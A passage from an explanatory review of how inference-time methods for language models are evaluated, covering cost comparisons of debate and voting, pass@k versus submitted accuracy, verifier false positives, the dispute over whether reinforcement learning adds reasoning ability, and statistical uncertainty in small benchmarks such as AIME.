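times as long as reading one. Here p is the number of bytes per parameter (0.5), F the number of operations a chip can perform per second (1,248 trillion), B the number of requests it handles together (16) and M its memory bandwidth (1,555 billion bytes per second). The result is about 12.5. With 64 requests at a time, it would be about 3, and debate would look correspondingly more expensive.

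The token counts from Bertalanič and Fortuna show how much such choices matter. For each GSM-Hard problem, Qwen read 15,812 tokens and wrote 2,428 in debate. In self-correction, it read 3,060 and wrote 2,336. The cost of debate relative to self-correction is therefore:

| Unit of cost | Debate ÷ self-correction |
|---|---|
| Answers | 1.0 |
| Generated tokens | 1.04 |
| Estimated time, if writing takes 12.5 times as long as reading | 1.4 |
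| Money, if a written token costs five times as much as one read | 1.9 |
| All tokens | 3.4 |

A researcher could describe the first two rows as a matched budget and the last as a threefold difference. The price ratio is only an example, and a real comparison would need the provider's prices. Ferreira and colleagues' debates likewise generated only 1.06 times as many tokens as voting but took 1.6 times as long. With plenty of hardware, debate could take even longer relative to voting, because independent answers can all be generated at once, while each debate round has to wait for the previous one.

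Counting only generated tokens can favour debate. In the corrected GPQA runs, debaters typically wrote about 0.6 times as many tokens as the voting control, because they reached a conclusion sooner after reading other answers, and they scored about the same. Debate could be a reasonable choice there if the provider charged little for input tokens. However, Tran and Kiela (2026), as summarised in *PACE* (2026), matched the number of thinking tokens and found that a single agent did as well as debate or better.

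The limit can also apply to the context window. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) uses this limit to argue for voting. If the window holds W tokens and the question and other fixed text take up f, a voter has W − f left for its own reasoning. In a debate among n agents whose messages are m tokens long, each agent has only W − f − (n − 1)m. Debate can outperform voting only if reading the other agents' messages helps more than the lost reasoning space would have. *PACE* cites a study by Nguyen and colleagues in which self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93 per cent of the settings with equal windows.

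Methods given the same token limit can still use very different numbers of tokens. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) allowed every method up to 960 generated tokens per question. On MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts, the median debate used 422 to 518 tokens, depending on the model, while the median three-answer vote used 26 to 117. Debate won there with Llama 3.1 8B, by 43.7 per cent to 40.3, but voting won with Ministral 3 8B. On GSM8K, voting won with Llama and a single answer won with Ministral. A team that tested only one of these four combinations of model and dataset could have recommended debate, voting or a single answer, depending on which combination it chose.

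## Repeated sampling: a correct answer found and a correct answer submitted

Voting over independent answers was a hard baseline for debate to beat, but if a model gets a question right only once in a hundred attempts, the right answer will almost never win the vote, however many samples the program draws. Researchers who want to know whether the model can produce that answer at all use pass@k, which counts a question as solved if at least one of k samples is right. Pass@k can be far higher than the accuracy of the answers a user would receive.

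### Three scores from the same samples

Suppose each sample for a question is right with probability p, independently of the others. All k samples are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k for that question is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A much stricter score is pass^k, the share of questions for which all k samples are right, which is p^k for a single question.

Someone who guesses at random among four options has p = 0.25 and scores 25 per cent at pass@1. The same guesser scores 1 − 0.75^4, or 68 per cent, at pass@4 and 99 per cent at pass@16, despite knowing no more than before. The guesser's pass^4, the chance that all four guesses are correct, is 0.4 per cent.

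Researchers don't know p, so they draw n samples, count the number c that are right, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right answer. If 2 of 10 samples are right, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no right answer, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78 per cent. Putting the observed share, 0.2, into the simpler formula gives only 67 per cent, and on average that shortcut gives too low a result. The matching estimate for pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), which is zero here because only two samples are right.

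Pass@k has to be calculated for each question before averaging. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example from MATH, a set of competition problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves the average problem 27 per cent of the time, which would put pass@10 at 96 per cent if all problems were equally hard. The actual figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

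Hariri and colleagues place these scores on one scale by measuring the share of questions on which at least t of the k samples are right. With t = 1 this is pass@k, and with t = k it is pass^k. With t just above k/2 it is a lower bound on voting accuracy, because an answer with more than half the votes must win. The right answer can also win with fewer votes if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

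Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@10 and pass^10 scores. Suppose one model always solves half the questions and never solves the rest, while another solves every question half the time. Both score 50 per cent at pass@1. The first also scores 50 per cent at pass@10 and pass^10, but the second scores 99.9 per cent at pass@10 and 0.1 per cent at pass^10. The second model is more useful to someone who can recognise a right answer, and the first is more useful to someone who needs to know which kinds of question they can trust the model with.

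### Ten thousand attempts at a problem

Much of the hope for repeated sampling comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which drew up to 10,000 samples per problem. Pass@k, which the paper calls coverage, kept rising over the whole range for nearly every model. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, solved 0.27 per cent of MATH problems with one sample and 57 per cent with 10,000. The rise often followed the curve log c ≈ a × k^b, where c is coverage and a and b are fitted constants. This suggested that developers could predictably raise accuracy by using more computation.

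Brown and colleagues' best-known result is on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems reported in software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open model, solved 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt per problem and 56 per cent with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43 per cent with one. This compares 250 attempts with one, but they also compare costs. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 per cent of the problems for $10.80 in total, whereas one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7 per cent for $51.

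The scores for repeated attempts also depend on the benchmark's tests, because a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes them. A programmer with equally good tests could use them to find the program that passes, but one with weaker tests might keep a faulty program. The benchmark's tests can also reject correct programs. For 11.3 per cent of the SWE-bench Lite problems, they gave inconsistent results on the same program. In CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, 35 of the 122 problems with listed Python solutions had at least one supposedly correct solution that failed the tests. Extra attempts therefore also give a model more chances to produce the particular output that the tests expect.

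Mathematics problems usually come without tests, so Brown and colleagues used the known answers to decide whether any sample was right. This makes pass@k an oracle-style metric, a score that uses the correct answer to choose, stop or count. They also selected answers without using the known ones, by voting and by two rules based on a reward model (a network trained to score responses). When they increased the number of samples per MATH problem from 100 to 10,000, the coverage (pass@k) of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. Among the three selection methods, the largest gain in accuracy was from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

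The accuracy of voting levels off because more votes only make the model's most common answer more likely to win. If a model gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and one particular wrong answer 45 per cent of the time, a vote over a few samples will often be right by luck, but a vote over 10,000 will almost always be wrong.

### Choosing among 80 answers

Hariri and colleagues measured the same gap with more recent models. They collected 80 samples from each of 20 model configurations on each of 120 competition mathematics problems. As the number of samples increased from one to 80, the median pass@k rose from 56.5 to 82.1 per cent, while the median share of problems on which every sample was right fell from 56.5 to 15.0 per cent.

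For the configuration with the best single-sample accuracy, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, they also compared ways of choosing an answer. All the rules chose from the same 80 responses, so the differences between them can't come from luck in generating the answers:

| Score or selection rule | Per cent |
|---|---|
| One sample | 75.6 |
| At least one of 80 right (pass@80) | 91.7 |
| All 80 right (pass^80) | 43.3 |
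| Most frequent answer | 78.3 |
| Response with the highest total log-probability | 77.5 |
| Response with the highest mean token log-probability | 65.8 |
| Verifier that saw the reference answer | 89.2 |

Voting over 80 samples improved on a single sample by less than three points. The two log-probability rules use the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it wrote, so they need no extra model. Choosing the response with the highest mean log-probability was worse than taking one at random, and it got worse as the number of samples grew. These probabilities measure how predictable the text was to the model, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. A larger set of samples is more likely to include a predictable but wrong response that gets the top score. A team that plotted pass@k for these samples would show a rising curve, while the accuracy of the answers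 it submitted by this rule would fall.

The verifier in the last row came close to pass@80 because it compared each response with the correct answer. Hariri and colleagues label it a diagnostic. Without that label, a reader could easily mistake it for the best selection rule in the table.

They also tested a verifier that a user could run, on 186 newer problems. Qwen3.6 scored each solution on its understanding of the problem, its reasoning and its conclusion, without access to the reference answer. For gpt-oss-20b at medium effort, pass@80 was 91.9 per cent and the accuracy of the chosen answers was 75.8 per cent. For Qwen3.6's own solutions, the figures were 94.6 and 86.6 per cent. A good verifier can therefore recover many of the right answers, though running it on 80 solutions per problem takes more compute.

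Pass@k is especially uninformative for multiple-choice questions. On 3,600 questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test with up to ten options per question, gpt-oss-20b at high effort was right in 45.0 per cent of single samples. Its pass@80 was 81.9 per cent and its pass^80 was 9.5 per cent. Random guessing among ten options would score more than 99.9 per cent at pass@80, about 18 points above the model. The model does worse because it often repeats the same wrong answer.

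### The ceiling set by a faulty verifier

Best-of-N and similar methods can turn a high pass@k into accuracy only if the verifier recognises right answers. Consider a program that samples until the verifier accepts an answer and then submits it. Let p be the chance that a sample is right and f the chance that a wrong one passes, and suppose that right ones always pass. Each sample then has three possible outcomes:

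- It is right, and the verifier accepts it, with probability p.
- It is wrong, and the verifier accepts it anyway, with probability (1 − p)f.
- It is wrong, and the verifier rejects it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

After a rejection, the program starts again with the same odds. The submitted answer is therefore right with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, this is 0.2 / 0.28, so accepted answers are right 71 per cent of the time at any budget. If the budget is N samples, Iyengar shows that the chance of submitting a right answer is this ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s is the chance that a sample passes, here 0.28. In per cent, the results are:

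| Samples allowed | Right answer exists (pass@N) | Right answer submitted | Wrong answer submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 57.6 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 89.3 | 68.8 | 27.5 |
| 20 | 98.8 | 71.3 | 28.5 |

Drawing more samples reduces the chance of having no answer to submit, but it can't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. It also increases the number of wrong answers submitted, which a table that reports only accuracy would not show.

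Using several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to MATH problems and found that a third of them were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Taking the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using one raised the acceptance rate for wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent and hardly changed accuracy. On GPQA, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, nine calls raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 samples. A paper that tested only one of these benchmarks could have found extra judging worthwhile or useless, depending on which one it used.

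### Selecting with one test suite and grading with another

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) worked out the consequences for programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the small set of tests that comes with each HumanEval problem as the verifier, then checked whether accepted programs were really correct using the much larger set in a later version, HumanEval+. For most models they drew 200 samples per problem. They did the same with MBPP, another set of short programming tasks, but drew 50 samples per problem.

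A faulty program can pass the original tests because they leave out some kinds of input. In one HumanEval problem, the program has to return the positive numbers from a list. One faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

Programs from weaker models that passed the original tests were more likely to fail the extended ones. For several models, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so even unlimited resampling could not help these models reach GPT-4o's accuracy.

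Stroebl and colleagues would not have seen the gap if they had used the original tests both to select and to grade programs. Every accepted program would have counted as correct by definition, f would have appeared to be zero, and the score would have equaled pass@k. Researchers can easily do this by accident, because a benchmark usually comes with a single test suite, which they need for grading. The same objection applies to the comparison on SWE-bench Lite, although Stroebl and colleagues did not measure how many wrong programs its tests accept.

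The term "false positive rate" can refer to rates with different denominators. Iyengar reports that it rises with ability on HumanEval, from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o, and calls this a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, who found that weaker models have more false positives. But Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which is f, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. A strong model's mistakes may be subtle enough to pass many tests, but because they are rare, most of its passing programs can still be right. If the weak model were right 10 per cent of the time and the strong one 90 per cent, Iyengar's rates would imply that 12 per cent of the weak model's passing programs were wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the strong model's.

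### When another attempt does harm

Installing a faulty program can be worse than having no program. Stroebl and colleagues scored each correct program as 1, gave each accepted faulty one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and scored the outcome as 0 if no program was accepted. They did not count the expense of computation. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. When the penalty was high enough, it was best not to use the model at all. At lower penalties, the best number varied widely, and for the Code Llama and Command models it could be much higher.

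Extra attempts do harm because problems differ in difficulty. For any one problem, an accepted answer is equally likely to be right on every attempt. But the model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, on which a passing program is more likely to be faulty.

Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results. In the model, 58 per cent of problems are easy, with an 87 per cent chance of success per attempt, the rest are hard, with a 13 per cent chance, and a quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. By the ceiling formula, accepted programs are right 96 per cent of the time on easy problems and 37 per cent on hard ones. If the tests reject the first program, the chance that the problem is hard rises from 42 to 83 per cent. If a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a second attempt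 has a positive expected value, but a third does not.

These results come from short programming tasks, and much of the effect comes from a subset with poor tests. People wrote these tests, whereas a user would often have to rely on tests written by a model, which could be better or worse. The ceiling applies to any task, not only programming, where wrong answers sometimes pass, but its height has to be measured for each combination of model, task and verifier.

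### When pass@k is the right measure

Pass@k is a fair measure of performance when the user has a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer. A formal proof checker comes closest to this. In a language such as Lean, a program checks every step of a proof, so f is zero and the ceiling is 100 per cent. Brown and colleagues used Lean on 130 mathematics problems, and a higher pass@k there meant that more problems were actually solved. If the checker rejects a valid proof or fails to finish checking it, the user can usually sample another. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. The paper also has to state k, since finding a proof on the ten-thousandth attempt takes much more compute than finding one on the first.

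Pass@k also suits attackers who can try many times and see when they have succeeded. Researchers can use it to find out what a model can solve, even if it rarely does. A better selection rule might help if pass@k is high, but probably not much if it is low.

Pass@k is an imperfect measure of reasoning, however, because it can count correct answers that the model reached through flawed arguments. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions step by step and found such cases across models, benchmarks and sampling methods. Drawing more samples did not eliminate these cases, and they affected pass@k more than the other metrics because one correct answer, even if reached by flawed reasoning, is enough to count a problem as solved. They also found that language models, including GPT-4o, were poor at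 detecting these flaws.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

A dispute about training shows how much a conclusion can depend on k. Many reasoning models are trained with reinforcement learning on checkable problems, which rewards correct answers and so makes the responses that led to them more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve.

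In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others, with these results in per cent:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly triples the score at k = 1 but lowers it by five points at k = 256. This can happen because 256 attempts are enough to find solutions that the base model produces very rarely. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 2 per cent of the time, and training raises this rate to 90 per cent on 60 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40. Pass@1 rises from 2 to 54 per cent, while pass@256 falls from 99 to 60 per cent.

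Yue and colleagues found the same crossing in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. They conclude that current training methods mostly make solutions the base model can already produce more likely, and can narrow the range of problems a model solves. When they raised the trained model's temperature to make its output as varied as the base model's, it still trailed at large k.

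Their own results do not uniformly support this conclusion. When they compared six training algorithms on the same 821 problems, three of the trained models scored between 69.2 and 69.7 per cent at pass@256, level with the base model or slightly above it. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, all six scored 0.2 to 1.2 points above the base model. These margins amount to a handful of problems, but they are more consistent with training leaving coverage unchanged than with training reducing it. The larger losses appear after longer training with one algorithm, so the choice of when to stop training can change the conclusion, as can the choice of k.

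The main reply came from Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that at large k the base model gets credit for right answers reached by wrong or incomplete reasoning. The concern is serious for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues used k as large as 1,024 there, and that many random guesses would include the correct answer to a given problem 64 per cent of the time.

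Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They removed AIME problems that the base model could occasionally answer without showing any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 had a similar shape. They also read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest of these problems, and found that the base model had at least one sound solution for five of six problems, and the trained model for four of six. This is reasonable evidence that the base model was not just guessing, but not enough to measure how much guessing contributed to the gap. They add that a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance, and they found the same pattern in programming. However, Wen and colleagues cite a study in which the trained model kept its lead on a newer set of programming problems.

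To measure reasoning directly, Wen and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if at least one of k samples had both a right answer and sound reasoning, according to a language-model judge. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B stayed ahead of its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tested the same trained model on AIME by ordinary pass@k and found that the base model overtook it at large k, so a change of metric was enough to reverse the result.

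The judge is an imperfect verifier. A problem counts as solved if the judge accepts even one flawed solution out of 1,024, which would probably inflate the base model's score, but the judge may also be biased toward the more explicit style of a trained reasoning model. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and considered it reliable. They also prove that training makes sound reasoning more likely, assuming that sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than unsound reasoning does. The assumption is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish whether the model learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

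Later papers have not settled it either. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that current training mostly preserves the base model's coverage, in mathematics and in other kinds of reasoning. It also cites researchers who think the pattern is limited to specialised fields in which the base model was already well trained. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points to a likely cause. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the attempts get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problems it can't yet solve. The paper argues that arranging the training problems into a curriculum can overcome this and raise pass@k even at large k.

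The trained model in the table is clearly better for a user who will take the first answer. Large values of k are more relevant to a researcher asking what training added, but no particular value marks the limit of a model's ability. As Yue and colleagues note, even random tokens would include a correct solution if k were astronomically large. They published whole curves, so readers can see where the two models cross. If they had reported only pass@1 or only pass@256, the choice of k would have determined which model looked better.

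## Gains on thirty competition problems that did not replicate

Yue and colleagues compared a trained model with its base model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which is among the most widely used tests of mathematical reasoning. With only 30 problems, one more right answer raises a score by 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested models whose developers had reported gains on AIME and similar sets, and could not reproduce several of those gains.

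Most of the retested methods were training methods, which change a model's weights, rather than inference-time methods. The measurement problem is largely the same for both, because both are scored on randomly sampled answers to a small set of questions.

### One protocol for every model

Developers had tested these models in very different ways. Across the 21 models that Hochlehnert and colleagues list, the temperature ranged from 0 to 0.7, the maximum answer length from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the number of answers per AIME problem from 1 to 64. For the retest, the researchers used the same software and type of chip throughout but tuned the sampling settings for each model. They ran AIME and AMC 2023, a set of 40 easier competition problems, with ten seeds each.

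The table shows their results for R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on text generated by its much larger R1, and for six models that other teams trained from it with reinforcement learning. Each entry is the mean pass@1 in per cent, followed by the standard deviation across the ten runs, which measures how far a single run typically falls from the mean.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
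|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B (base) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 71.5 ± 3.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 3.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 73.0 ± 5.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 69.2 ± 5.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 5.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 78.8 ± 4.1 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 76.2 ± 4.6 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points for their three models on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench, a larger set of olympiad problems. In the retest, the models beat their base model by 0.2 to 2.6 points on AIME 2024 and by at most 1.3 on OlympiadBench. DeepScaleR's gain did replicate, at 8.3 points on AIME 2024 and 8.0 on AIME 2025.

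Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly, and that FastCuRL's smaller gain on AIME 2025 indicates overfitting, meaning its training suited the older problems better than new ones. The evidence for this distinction is weak, because FastCuRL scored higher than DeepScaleR or within a point of it on every other benchmark. The distinction rests on a difference of 3.3 points on AIME 2025, which is one problem out of 30.

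The evidence of overfitting is stronger for models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Oat-Zero beat this base model by 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but by only 0.1 on AIME 2025. LIMR beat it by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 but scored 0.9 points below it on AIME 2025. Some training methods produced large gains on both sets. Training OpenThinker to imitate written reasoning raised its score from 12.3 to 30.5 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 7.3 to 26.0 per cent on AIME 2025.

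### What ten runs can settle

A score on 30 problems is uncertain for two reasons. The model might answer the same problems differently on another run, and a different set of 30 problems might have been easier or harder for it. If a test has q questions and the model answers each one r times, the variance of its accuracy is

(b + w / r) / q

Here w is the within-question variance, or how much the result on one question changes from run to run, and b is the between-question variance, or how much the questions differ in difficulty for this model. More runs reduce only the part that comes from w.

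Both can be worked out from the base model's 28.7 ± 4.8. A single run has a standard deviation of 0.048, so w = 30 × 0.048² = 0.069. Right-or-wrong results with a mean of 0.287 have a total variance of 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.205, which leaves 0.136 for b. The square roots of the two parts of the formula give these errors, in percentage points:

| Runs | Error from sampling | Error from the choice of questions | Combined |
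|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 64 | 0.6 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Ten runs are enough to measure how well the model does on these 30 problems. If the problems are meant to represent competition mathematics in general, as papers usually imply, an error of about 6.7 points remains no matter how many runs are added. Halving that error would take 120 problems.

These figures are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of an average, whereas the 4.8 in the results table is the standard deviation of single runs. Readers can easily confuse the two because both appear after a ± sign. A conference checklist printed in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes an item for authors to state which one they are reporting.

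Hochlehnert and colleagues infer that the methods don't significantly outperform the base model because the retested scores fall within the range of its single runs. But the retested scores are averages of ten runs, which are much more precise than single runs. STILL-3 leads the base model by 6.0 points on AIME 2024, and the standard error of that difference, counting only variation between runs, is √(5.5²/10 + 4.8²/10) = 2.3 points. The lead is 2.6 times its standard error, so STILL-3 is probably better on those 30 problems. On AIME 2025, its lead is only 1.7 points with a standard error of 2.6, so the improvement may not extend to other problems. Open-RS2's lead of 2.6 points on AIME 2024 is smaller than its standard error of 2.9.

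The formula also assumes that the problems are a random sample, which they may not be if they appeared in the models' training data. An error of 6.7 points does not account for this possibility. *VeRA* (2026) reports results for 16 models on fresh variants of AIME problems. MiniMax M2 lost 29.0 points, twice the average loss, and another model fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth.

### Comparing answers to the same questions

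If one model scores 29 per cent and another 37, each with an error of 6.9 points, the gap looks like nothing. But both models answered the same problems, and a set that happens to be hard for one will usually be hard for the other. A paired comparison takes the difference between the two models on each question and then averages the differences, so that most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. The variance of the average difference is

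(d + (w₁ + w₂) / r) / q

where d is the variance of the true differences from question to question, and w₁ and w₂ are the two models' within-question variances. If both models find the same questions hard, d is much smaller than b.

If both models have the base model's variances and their chances of solving each problem have a correlation of 0.9, then d = 2 × 0.136 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.027. With ten runs, the standard error of the difference is 3.7 points, compared with 9.7 if the models had answered two separate sets of 30 problems. DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points would be 2.2 times the paired standard error but smaller than the unpaired one. The correlation of 0.9 is only an illustration. Anyone can calculate the real correlation from the model outputs that Hochlehnert and colleagues released.

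*Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that repeated runs reduce the noise on each problem but don't add independent problems, so a significance test should use the problem as its unit. Treating ten answers to each of 30 problems as 300 independent results would make the score look far more precise than it is, even in a paired comparison.

*Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) shows one way to calculate a confidence interval for the difference between two models. It first averages each problem's results over seeds. It then uses a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws problems at random from the test set, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. The spread of those differences gives the interval.

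### The same problem at inference time

An inference-time method doesn't change the model's weights, so it avoids the variation that comes from training. Two training runs of the same recipe can produce models of different quality, and ten test runs of one finished model don't reveal this. Results still vary with random sampling and the choice of questions. In the experiments described earlier, Potamitis and colleagues found that a single run of each inference-time method could easily fail to identify the better of the top two.

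Some inference-time methods hide the uncertainty instead. Self-consistency makes a score more stable because a vote over many samples gives nearly the same answer each time. In the extreme case, a method would solve the same 28.7 per cent of problems on every run and never solve the rest. Its standard deviation across seeds would be zero, and a table would report "28.7 ± 0.0". But w would also be zero, so all of the 0.205 variance would lie between questions, and the error from the choice of 30 problems would be 8.3 points. Someone who compared this method with single answers and looked only at the variation across seeds would trust its score too much.

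Inference-time methods suit paired tests because researchers can apply two ways of choosing an answer to the same stored samples. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026) does this. It generates 64 answers per prompt, lets every method choose from the same number of them, and reports confidence intervals from a paired bootstrap over prompts. It repeats the generation with a second seed to check that the main result doesn't depend on one set of samples.

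### Temperature, hardware and the wording of the test

Settings can also shift scores, and averaging over more runs does not remove these shifts. When Hochlehnert and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 1, average scores moved by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but less stable scores. Varying top-p, which restricts sampling to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p, moved scores by up to 8 points. Cutting the maximum answer length lowered scores too.

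The same model also got different scores on different hardware. Across five computing clusters, one Open-RS model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points and R1-Distill-7B's by up to 6. Chance would explain some of this. If a single run has a standard deviation of 6 points, and ten runs are averaged on each of five identical machines, the highest and lowest averages will typically differ by more than 4 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues also compared two evaluation programs. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6 with both, while another model scored 22.2 with one and 17.7 with the other. With only three seeds, that gap could be noise.

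In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) isolated one of the causes. They gave an unchanged model the same 200 problems twice at temperature zero. Between the two runs, 16 answers switched between right and wrong when the server processed 64 requests at a time, but only 4 did when it processed them one at a time. Grouping requests can alter the rounding in the model's calculations, and a tiny difference can change a token and then everything after it.

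Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation is All You Need*, studied details that papers seldom mention. They tested four R1-Distill models, with 64 answers per question, and first reran the same configuration to see how much scores moved by chance. The largest change was 1.4 points. They then changed one detail at a time:

- **Version of the data set.** Public copies of AIME differ in how they treat figures. Some describe them in drawing code and others leave them out. Scores differed by up to 3.9 points between versions, and were usually higher with the full description.
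- **Position of the right answer.** In GPQA Diamond, which is multiple-choice, moving the correct option changed scores by more than 5 points in most cases. The models did best when the correct option always came first, which is the default in some evaluation programs.
- **Position of the instruction.** Putting the request to reason step by step before the question instead of after it changed scores by less than 2 points.

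In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues ran every question 16 times with the same seed. For the smallest model, the average stopped changing after the first run in 37 of 48 tests and after the second in the other 11, because the repeats produced nearly the same answers. A paper could truthfully report such an average as the result of 16 runs, although it would contain little more information than a single run.

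Their 64-answer score for R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024 was 31.2 per cent, compared with 28.7 in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues. The gap is small enough to be chance, and the settings also differed. But 31.2 is almost exactly the score of Open-RS2, the best of the three Open-RS models, so testing the base model in a different laboratory changed its score about as much as the training had appeared to.

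### Baselines that started too low

Errors in the baseline score are especially damaging when a paper claims an improvement. In a 2025 post, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They found that most reported a score before training well below the one published by the model's developer or by Hochlehnert and colleagues. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the published score for the untrained one. Prabhu also worked on *A Sober Look*, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.

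A base model can score badly for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. It may find the right answer but not put it where the scoring program looks, or it may run into a length limit. Training can then raise the score by teaching the model the expected format. Chandak and colleagues argue that a better prompt or better sampling settings would have produced the same gain without training.

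In *Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random, regardless of whether its answers were right. Its score on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4 per cent, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3 per cent for the same untrained model. From that baseline, the gain would be 6.5 points with random rewards and 14.2 with correct ones, and a third version, which rewarded the model only for putting an answer in the required box, would have lowered the score by about a point.

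These subtractions mix scores from two protocols, and a better prompt might also have helped the trained models. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun the models, although Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026), in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, describe the work as an attempted replication. The comparison shows that the papers had not established how much training improved reasoning. To show that training had not improved reasoning at all, Chandak and colleagues would have needed to test each model before and after training under the same improved protocol.

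Shao and colleagues had already warned that the model was very sensitive to prompts. In a follow-up post, they reported that their results held across several prompts. They also found that adding meaningless placeholder text to each question raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over the standard prompt. Training with random rewards raised it by only 2 points more. The placeholder result supports the criticism that much of the gain did not require training, but it also fits the thesis of Spurious Rewards that training brought out abilities the model already had.

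Results on other models and newer problems also support the thesis. Random rewards gave Llama and OLMo models little or no improvement. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random or deliberately wrong rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the model's training data ended, rewards other than the correct ones changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. In the abstract of a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues state that large gains on Qwen models can come from random rewards without any real improvement in capability. Researchers also disagree about whether such gains appear reliably. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm.

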